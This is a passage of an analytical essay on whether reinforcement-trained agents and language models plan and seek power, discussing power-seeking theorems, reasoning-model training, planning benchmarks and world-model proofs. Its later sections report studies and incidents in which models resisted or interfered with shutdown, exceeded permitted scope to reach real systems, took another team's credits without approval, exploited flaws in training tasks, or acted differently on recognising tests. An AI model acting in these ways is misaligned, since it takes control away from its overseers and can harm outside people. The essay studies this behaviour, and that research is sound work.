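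An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be the best one, either. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an environment in which one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to one with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal only one time in three. This can happen because power is an average over goals. Suppose one route is worth 9, 2 and 2 for three different goals, and another is worth 3 for each of them. The first has the higher average, but the second is better for two of the three goals.

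None of this refers explicitly to planning, and a table could contain an optimal policy. But the table would need the best action for every situation, including those never reached in training, and something would have to work out those entries in advance. Assuming optimality therefore assumes what planning is supposed to explain, which is how an agent does the right thing for its goal in new situations.

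### Retargetable training

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the agent doesn't need to be optimal. Its theorem applies to any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a choice of outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* if, whenever a setting makes it choose from a small set of outcomes, rearranging that setting makes it choose from a larger set instead. For example, swapping the rewards for "switched off" and "kitchen" makes the robot go right instead of left. If every setting that leads to the small set has *n* different rearrangements that lead to the large one, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the large set as to the small one.

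Some very unintelligent procedures are retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses one particular outcome if the number is 1, and one of the others if it isn't. Five of the six settings therefore lead it to choose from the larger set. A procedure that makes the same choice whatever the setting isn't retargetable.

Another of their procedures picks a final outcome at random, which also favours the larger set, and then acts to bring that outcome about. They compare the difference between this and acting at random to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A driver who picks a destination at random still has to know the way. So the theorem doesn't require an agent to choose the best outcome, but it does require something that can bring about whichever outcome is chosen,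 which is the difficult part in a complicated world.

A model-free training method can supply this ability. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that plays Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring a temple full of traps, and gets reward for the items it holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword is a few rooms away. If the key is worth more, a trained agent may stay in the first room, but swapping the two rewards will make training produce an agent that leaves to get the sword, provided the training method explores well enough to find it. DQN, an early method from DeepMind, never got out of the first room, so no change of reward could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable because they can discover more of what is possible.

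The agent that fetches the sword might do so entirely by habit, because retargetability is a property of the training method and doesn't restrict how the trained policy computes its moves. So the objection is right that planning isn't necessary for behaviour that keeps options open. But the agent learned to leave the room in an environment where leaving was rewarded. We can't infer from Turner and Tadepalli's theorem what the same agent would do if the first room contained a switch that turned the agent off. To extend the theorem to advanced AI in the real world, they speculate that a highly capable agent may come to use a model of its environment to optimise goals represented inside it. This step relies on something very like planning.

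### Trained agents in new situations

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address new situations directly. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent has learned one of them. The agent then has to choose for the first time whether to shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that it will probably avoid shutdown.

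We can tell from the cleaning robot's rewards how it should value a clean floor and a flat battery, but not how it would value a garage it has never entered. Goals that rank the garage first and goals that rank it last may therefore both fit its training perfectly. Counting these goals gives much the same result as in the two-door example, because being off is only one of many outcomes.

This is closer to the real worry than a theorem about optimal policies, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the agent has learned a goal. The robot must act on that goal when it faces the shutdown choice, not just have behaved consistently with it in the past. To do that, it needs some way to tell that shutdown would interfere with the goal, and a docking habit doesn't provide one.

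### What every version assumes

Some writers on AI risk say that the danger comes from the tasks themselves and has little to do with an AI's psychology. They argue that a plan drawn at random from all those that would achieve some extraordinarily difficult feat of technology would probably be disastrous for people, because most such plans would involve using enormous resources and removing anything in the way.

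Turner has since argued against this. The world determines which plans would work and how much success an agent gives up by choosing a safe one, but not which plan the agent chooses. Even drawing plans at random, with shorter ones more likely, is an assumption about how an agent comes up with plans. A system that refuses to lie will settle on a different plan from one that doesn't care, though both face the same options. Turner also points out that the claim about dangerous tasks, that most successful *plans* are harmful, is easy to confuse with instrumental convergence, the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions.

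Turner's theorems also make assumptions of this kind, since they apply only to agents whose choices depend on their goals in certain ways. They don't apply to an agent that imitates cautious people whatever reward function its designers have in mind, because changing that function won't change the agent's choices. They also don't apply to an agent whose heuristics never respond to the prospect of shutdown.

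The recent philosophy paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* raises a related doubt about how much the theorems predict. It argues that results which depend on strong assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, which was meant to hold for a wide range of both. It concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may not help much in predicting what future systems will do. According to the paper, the thesis is likely to be more predictive when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. A little extra influence may not be worth what an agent gives up to get it, just as building a company isn't worthwhile for most people, but control over nearly everything would help with almost any goal.

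An opportunity of that kind would also be unlike anything in training. Developers can reward a system for requesting computers or collecting keys, but they can't realistically let it practise taking control of a country. A system that relies on habits formed on small tasks might not respond to such an opportunity, or might respond without making use of it, but a planner with a good enough model could recognise it the first time it appeared.

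## Planning and instrumental behaviour in language models trained by reinforcement

Unlike the DRC, language models contain a great deal of information about people, companies and computers, and developers now train them heavily with reinforcement learning. This makes them much closer to the systems in Carlsmith's argument. But they are a less clean test of model-free learning, because much of that information comes from text that people wrote.

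### How reward trains a reasoning model

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained by reinforcement to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. Training usually starts from a *base model*, which has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program compares each final result with the known solution. If two of eight answers are right, those two score 1, the other six score 0, and the average is 0.25. GRPO, a widely used method, takes this average as its baseline, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. It then rescales these differences and updates the model to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

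This is the policy-gradient rule that trained the cleaning robot, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. It is model-free and crude. When a right answer includes a pointless detour, the rule reinforces the detour too. If all eight answers are wrong, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported an early and influential case. Its first model, R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement directly from the base model, without worked examples of reasoning. The rewards came from simple rules that checked whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning was in the required format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school pupils, R1-Zero's success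 rate on a single attempt rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to correct itself. An intermediate version wrote "wait" partway through one equation and went back over its steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began the full R1's training by having it imitate thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, trained the model to imitate selected answers, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning aimed partly at helpfulness and harmlessness. We therefore can't infer from R1's behaviour what reward alone produces.

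Even R1-Zero is a doubtful case of reinforcement learning producing planning, because its base model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, which presumably included people working through problems and catching their own mistakes. The DRC, by contrast, started with random weights and no examples of anyone playing Sokoban.

### Whether reinforcement adds ability or draws it out

Researchers test what a base model could already do by giving it many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem in only 2 per cent of attempts has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the base model catches up with the model trained by reinforcement when both get hundreds of attempts, reinforcement has mainly made the base model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

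*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which standard reinforcement often improved success on the first attempt without increasing the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts, and sometimes reduced that number. The paper attributes this to the model learning only from answers it happens to produce. The model most needs new methods on problems just beyond its reach, but it produces no successful answers to those problems that could be reinforced. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum can help the model get past this limit.

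*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement can create new abilities by improving simpler skills that the model already has. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps to solve and the base model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time. It completes all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail even with 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 90 per cent, the model solves the problem in 12 per cent of attempts, which is in practice a new ability even though none of the steps is new.

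*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison, using 120 AIME problems to test a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a copy trained with GRPO. The two models then generated answers together. The base model supplied the next token wherever both models preferred the same one, and the reinforced model supplied it where they differed, at about 4 per cent of positions.

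| How the answer is written | Success on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the reinforced model's choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Reinforced model alone | 19.3% |

The reinforced model nearly always began with "Alright", and that word alone recovered about a third of the improvement. Most of the rest came from later choices. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce it, although the reinforced model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times.

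This supports the view that the base model already had most of the skills. However, 4 per cent of the tokens can greatly affect an answer, because everything after a borrowed token builds on it. The jointly written answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Zhang and colleagues did not examine how the reinforced model chooses the borrowed tokens, so it may be looking ahead or following learned rules about which approach tends to work.

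With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed method solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the reinforced model solved 61.4 per cent, which fits the finding that reinforcement narrows the range of answers a model tries. These figures need some caution because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time.

The dispute matters more for whether model-free learning can produce planning than for the argument about instrumental goals. If the model learned to plan during pretraining and reinforcement learning only made it plan more often, it is poor evidence that reinforcement learning can produce planning. But the model would still plan, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on how it learned to.

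### Results on planning problems

Until recently, language models did badly on formal planning problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models on 360 fresh problems from eight domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and Sokoban. Each model received a formal description of the objects, the goal, and what every action requires and changes. It had to write a complete list of actions without tools, and a program checked whether the list worked. The researchers compared the models with classical planners, which search with algorithms that people designed. In a second version of the test, random strings replaced all meaningful names.

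| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues attribute the large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mostly to training for reasoning. That is plausible, but the two models probably differ in other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning.

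Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised a domain despite its random names. In its written reasoning, for example, it identified Sokoban from the structure of the rules. But it never identified four of the domains, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names than with ordinary ones, so remembering familiar puzzles can't account for most of its success.

Some of the valid plans ran to hundreds of steps, but a long plan doesn't necessarily need much look-ahead. GPT-5 produced a plan of 1,729 steps in a domain about running a lift, where carrying passengers one at a time is enough. In the blocks domain, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the required stacks from scratch, which also works every time. In Sokoban, where an early push can make the level unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and the best classical planner solved 22. The models did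 especially well in domains with repetitive patterns of actions. They can produce working plans, but they seem to rely on general procedures more than on comparing many alternatives.

PlanBench, an older and easier test, has little value left for testing the best models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97 per cent on four of PlanBench's problem sets without help. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6 per cent, with large differences between the sets.

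### Long tasks

Planning puzzles are short compared with the work that models now do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

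The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent whatever the assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

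Progress is uneven across tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement is easy to apply because a program can check the answers.

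Success on a 27-hour task is some evidence of planning, because early decisions in a project affect what is possible later. If a task had 200 steps and no mistake could be repaired, a model would have to get more than 99.6 per cent of its steps right to finish half the time. But programmers can repair most mistakes, and so can a model that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. A model could therefore finish a long task by responding to each result as it comes, so the length of the tasks it can complete, which is what time horizons measure, doesn't show how far ahead it plans.

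A better test of planning would make an early choice irreversible and delay its consequences. For example, a model might have to choose a format for a company's records, delete the originals, and much later receive a request that one of the formats can't handle. If the model could have predicted the request from documents it read at the start, choosing the right format would be good evidence that it had looked ahead.

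### Written reasoning and the computation behind the answer

A reasoning model often writes text that looks like planning. It might describe two ways to do a task, predict that one will fail, and choose the other. If the text guides what the model does, this meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions, with much of the plan in the text instead of in the activations. That would be consistent with the finding that when a model writes out its reasoning, its activations mostly support the next step.

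But the model may have reached its answer without using the reasoning it wrote, and training that rewards only the final answer doesn't penalise this. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) studies this problem. In one of its measures, a second model guesses the answer from the reasoning alone, then from the reasoning and the question together. If the reasoning is complete, adding the question shouldn't change the guess. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the reasoning complete or to make the answer depend on it.

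The words a model writes can also affect its answer for reasons unrelated to their meaning. The word "Alright" raised the base model's success rate by about a third, although it has no mathematical content. To find out whether a written plan guides a model, researchers need to change the plan and check whether the model's actions change to match, much as Bush and colleagues did by editing the DRC's routes.

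### Rival explanations of instrumental behaviour

Suppose an AI agent runs a company's cloud service, finds that its budget is too small, and takes another team's credits without approval. Like the system that requested extra computers, it may have planned this as a means or be following a reinforced habit. With language models there are at least two other possible explanations:

- **Imitation:** the agent continues a pattern from human text, which contains plenty of resourceful employees who bend the rules.
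- **Ambiguous instructions:** the agent can't tell whether the approval rule matters more than the service.

Ambiguity is compatible with any of the others because it concerns how the agent understands its task, not how it chooses its actions, so an agent that misunderstands its priorities may still plan carefully.

The best-known experiments test whether models resist being shut down. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), thirteen models worked on simple tasks over more than 100,000 trials. Several sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere, though the rate varied greatly with the model and the wording.

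Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a similar set-up, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was partway through some maths problems when it learned that its next step would shut the machine down before it could submit its answers. The researchers ran each version of the set-up about 1,000 times and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model was trying to save its work.

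| Instructions or timing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same statement, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive. The last row is the strongest evidence for this. An agent that resisted only to finish the problems would have no reason to resist after finishing them, whereas an agent that valued its own survival, or imitated stories about machines fighting for their lives, would have as much reason as before.

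For the same reason, the results don't count against planning as a means. A commenter on the post argued that the models had followed exactly the logic of instrumental convergence, and that clear instructions merely outweighed it. Another replied that this logic was narrow, since shutdown would stop one task, and that the results showed no general tendency towards self-preservation. The first commenter saw no real difference between the narrow logic and the general tendency, because a model that thinks harder will notice that survival helps with many tasks. But the model would also need goals that outlast the task, and in this experiment it complied as soon as the task was over.

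In 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini did not comply with an instruction to allow shutdown, its written reasoning discussed whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Some of the resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve the puzzle.

### Comparing models with and without reinforcement

If reinforcement encourages instrumental behaviour, models should show more of it afterwards. He and colleagues (2025) built a set of scenarios called InstrumentalEval to ask whether models trained by reinforcement are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used its 76 scenarios to compare three versions of the Qwen3 model: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a "Thinking" version built for longer reasoning. A short addition to each prompt either encouraged instrumental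 behaviour or forbade it. Another model then judged whether the response proposed or endorsed such behaviour. These are the results for the larger of two sizes:

| Version | Instrumental responses when encouraged | When forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Instruction-following | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The Thinking version was no more instrumental overall than the instruction-following one. The difference between them in the last column amounts to about one scenario. At the smaller model size, the Thinking version scored higher in both conditions, so there is no clear pattern. The three versions also differ in ways other than reinforcement, and the scenarios measure what a model writes, not what it does with tools.

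The base model's results are the most informative because it had not yet been trained with reward. It still often proposed actions such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring access, even when the prompt forbade them. Learning from text is evidently enough to produce such responses, which supports the imitation explanation, at least for answers to written scenarios. In University of California research, models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and Fortune (2026) reports a similar suggestion that they may have learned this from text about people protecting one another.

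Other studies show that reward can change behaviour more directly. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in repeated games against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to exploit that opponent. It then behaved more selfishly than the original model in other games and questionnaires. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned, without being told to, to exploit flaws in their training tasks when doing so earned reward. Neither result requires planning, but both suggest that a reinforced tendency can be broader than a habit specific to one task, so it may persist in unfamiliar settings.

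### Findings from AI laboratories in 2026

Evidence from more capable models comes largely from the companies that make them. A *system card* is a developer's report on the tests it ran before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In November the rating for Mythos 5.2 was still "low", and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

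The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model exceeded the permitted scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. A model that believed its instructions might have been planning towards its assigned task while mistaken about where it was. This is more like the robot returning to a charger it doesn't know is broken than like seeking power, though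 the effects on outsiders are just as real. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

These incidents occurred while models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, so they are better evidence of overreach in pursuit of a goal than of a desire for power in itself. Tests may also understate or overstate what models would do elsewhere, because models increasingly recognise them. According to Mythos 5.2's system card, as cited in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32 per cent. cheema complains that the card barely estimates whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse.

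### Removing the usefulness of the shortcut

The devaluation experiments with rats suggest separating planning from habit by making the instrumental step useless and seeing whether the behaviour stops. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did something close to this with ten models and seven office-like computing tasks, including the cloud budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. The researchers changed the conditions and recorded the models' actions rather than their stated intentions.

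| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Forbidden, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Same, with the model's existence also at stake | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden and official procedure blocked | 37 |

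The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. When the official procedure for the budget task was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred another team's credits and wrote that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Between the two conditions that permitted the shortcut, the number of cases fell from 17 to 1 when the shortcut was no longer useful. Ambiguity about permission can't explain the drop, because permission was the same in both. Raising the stakes had almost no effect, so the behaviour did not depend on dramatic language, as it might have if the models were imitating familiar stories. In most cases the models had tried the official procedure first, which also suggests that they took the shortcut to finish the task.

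A habit could still produce this pattern if it responds to the right cue. For example, a model might have learned to try another route whenever a task is unfinished, and a condition that makes the shortcut useless may also remove that cue. The cleaning robot that avoids chargers with a red light is flexible in the same limited way. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their results support a role for instrumental incentives, but they found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

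A sharper version would keep all the familiar cues, including the budget shortfall, the deadline and the transfer tool, but the agent would first read a finance notice saying that transferred credits can't be spent until next month. A control group would read an irrelevant notice. An agent that predicts consequences should combine the notice with what it knows about the deadline and not take the credits. An agent that reacts to the shortfall, or continues a familiar story about a resourceful employee, would probably take them anyway. As in the experiments with people, the researchers would have to check afterwards that the agent had understood the notice.

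Running the test on copies of the model saved throughout training would help separate the remaining explanations. If the behaviour comes from imitating text, it should be present before reinforcement begins. If it is a reinforced habit, it should appear or grow stronger during training, especially if similar shortcuts earned reward. If the model instead becomes better at ignoring useless shortcuts while still taking useful ones, reinforcement is making its behaviour more sensitive to consequences. The ability to predict those consequences may or may not have come from pretraining.

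## Whether general intelligence requires planning

If general intelligence requires planning, any AI general enough to be dangerous will have the ability that the argument for instrumental goals relies on, however developers trained it. Discussions of this question often run three claims together:

1. A general agent must contain a world model.
2. It must choose its actions by planning.
3. It must be able to plan when a task calls for it.

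An agent could contain a world model without using it to plan. It could also be able to plan but act mostly from habit, as people do. Only the claim about world models has been proved mathematically, and the proof covers a narrower version than people usually have in mind.

An example will help compare the views. A cargo ship has sunk in a busy strait with 3,000 tonnes of a toxic chemical on board, and its tanks will rust through in about two years. Nobody has raised a ship like it, and the salvage company has no second ship to practise on. The company has to decide which tanks to empty first, where to cut and where to attach the lifting cables. A bad early cut may break the hull a year later.

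### A proof about world models

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour could arise in agents that keep reacting to what they perceive, with no internal representation of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that agents that can achieve many different goals must have such a representation.

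Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which one it is in. The effects of actions may be random, but their probabilities don't change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal as well as its observations, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

The simplest goals are to reach a given state or take a given action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Other goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed sequence of steps or find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

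On every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent learned or what is inside it.

Under these conditions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its first move can estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The error of the estimate P̂ is limited:

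|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70 per cent of the time, and we want to discover this figure from the robot's choices alone. We give it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or turn right and then have it open more than *k* times in ten pushes. The robot can't make the door less sticky, so the best it can do is pick the likelier alternative, and we can see which one it picked from its first turn.

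| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

With 10 pushes, a perfect robot switches from right to left when *k* reaches 7. To get the estimate, we subtract half a push from the switching point and divide by the number of pushes, which gives 6.5 / 10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

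A robot with a δ of 0.4 may choose the worse alternative if that alternative's chance of success is at least 60 per cent of the better one's. It must still turn right at 6, but it may turn either way at 7, so we would estimate 0.65 or 0.75. Even an agent that usually fails must give accurate answers if its goals are long enough. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, for which the formula limits a perfect agent's error to about 0.14. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same limit at depth 201.

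The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If the robot has to reach every goal with its next action, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. When all its actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good whether the door opens on 1 per cent of pushes or 99 per cent, so we cannot learn from its choices how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure for estimating such probabilities from these agents' choices can guarantee any limit on its error. The longer goals reveal more because they make the robot compare how often the door opens with a number that we choose.

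### Why a world model is not a plan

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. They mean any agent that meets their conditions will contain a world model, even if nobody gave it one. Model-free training could still produce such an agent. They say they have proved only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

"Contain" here means that someone else could reconstruct the probabilities from the agent's choices. A table listing the right first move for every goal would pass the same test, although it predicts nothing when it runs. No real agent could store such a table for long goals, so an agent that meets the conditions probably has a more compact way to get its answers, perhaps with an internal model. The theorem doesn't depend on this argument about storage. If a world model has to be a representation that makes predictions, the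 theorem leaves open whether the agent has one. Some writers use the term more broadly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) discusses language models as implicit world models, alongside models learned for planning and control.

The experiment that accompanies the theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because its designers built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. It shows that the method can recover a model that is known to be there, but it provides no evidence about what reward alone would produce. The conference version of the paper, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*, describes an environment with 20 states and five actions, with randomly generated effects. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and answered questions about fairly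 short goals, and 0.031 with 10,000 steps and much longer goals. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption.

An agent can also have a good model available and fail to benefit from it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents based on vision-language models a world model that they could consult before acting. The agents generally did worse when they were required to consult it than when it was optional. In some episodes GPT-5 never consulted it, even when instructed to do so before each action. Besides a model, planning requires skills such as knowing what to simulate and how to use the result.

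### Extensions and criticism of the theorem

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. It also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each with only two alternative sequences.

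Oddly, the extension to hidden states implies that an agent that does well on these goals must "know" how the environment works, even if every state looks identical to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require hardly any intelligent movement. An agent with unlimited time can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times. Its only real decision is its initial bet on which count is more likely. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of to the hidden states, it might not need to know the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents lost something by taking longer.

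The proof tests whether an agent can bet accurately on how often something will happen, which is only a small part of what people mean by general intelligence. This seems to me the theorem's most important limit. A system might be good at finding a safe order of work, which is what the salvage company needs, and still be bad at betting on whether a pump will start on more than 63 of its next 100 tries.

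Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal up to a given depth. They prove that any imperfect policy that depends only on the current state and the goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, an agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible on each of 500 consecutive subgoals does less than 1 per cent as well as possible overall.

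Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, meaning one result of one action in one state. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its choices determine the transition's probability with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, plus a term for the agent's failures. The agent's model can be completely wrong elsewhere. On a shopping website, for example, success may depend on logging in and submitting the order, so mistaken beliefs about the other pages do no harm. The procedure needs the true probability as an input to certify the agent's estimate, so it can't certify estimates of probabilities we don't already know.

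These results bear on the argument for instrumental goals mainly through strategic awareness, an agent's grasp of what power would make possible. An agent that achieved long goals of every kind in the real world would have to carry information about what happens when people switch it off or give it more computers. But real agents are competent only in some areas. A salvage system might have an excellent model of the hull but such a poor one of the harbour authority that it couldn't work out how to get around an inspection. The theorem also doesn't show that a system with excellent models of both would use those models to choose a plan.

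### Carlsmith's reasons to expect planning

The claim that a general agent must plan every action is the easiest to reject. People pull a hand away from a hot stove without planning, and a chess network can play at grandmaster level without tree search. Richens and colleagues themselves say that deliberate planning is neither necessary nor desirable in every situation. The argument for instrumental goals doesn't depend on this claim, because a system that plans only once a month could still seek power when it does. Such a system would be harder to catch, since tests on routine work might never trigger its planning.

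The claim that a general agent must be *able* to plan is more plausible and matters more. Carlsmith makes the related prediction that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that plan with strategic awareness, and he gives three reasons.

The first is usefulness, on which he puts the most weight. Planning is a powerful way to get a particular result in a complicated, unfamiliar environment that allows little trial and error. Running a scientific experiment, selling a new product and raising the ship are all tasks of this kind. Strategic awareness also helps, because a system that does such work has to understand the people and organisations involved. Even a system that only answers questions could benefit from planning what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

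Carlsmith's second reason is that the available techniques may produce planners even for tasks that don't need them. Training a separate system for every job is expensive, and many jobs have little data. It may be cheaper to train one system that understands the world broadly and learns new tasks quickly, and the best way to get such a system may be to train a planner. Carlsmith compares this to making tables out of wood: nobody wants a table to be flammable, but there is an incentive to make flammable tables if wood is the cheapest material.

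A network trained for something that doesn't look like planning, such as predicting text, might also learn to plan as it becomes more sophisticated, because planning helps with the task. Its designers might be unable to tell. The DRC is a small example, although its designers hoped it would plan.

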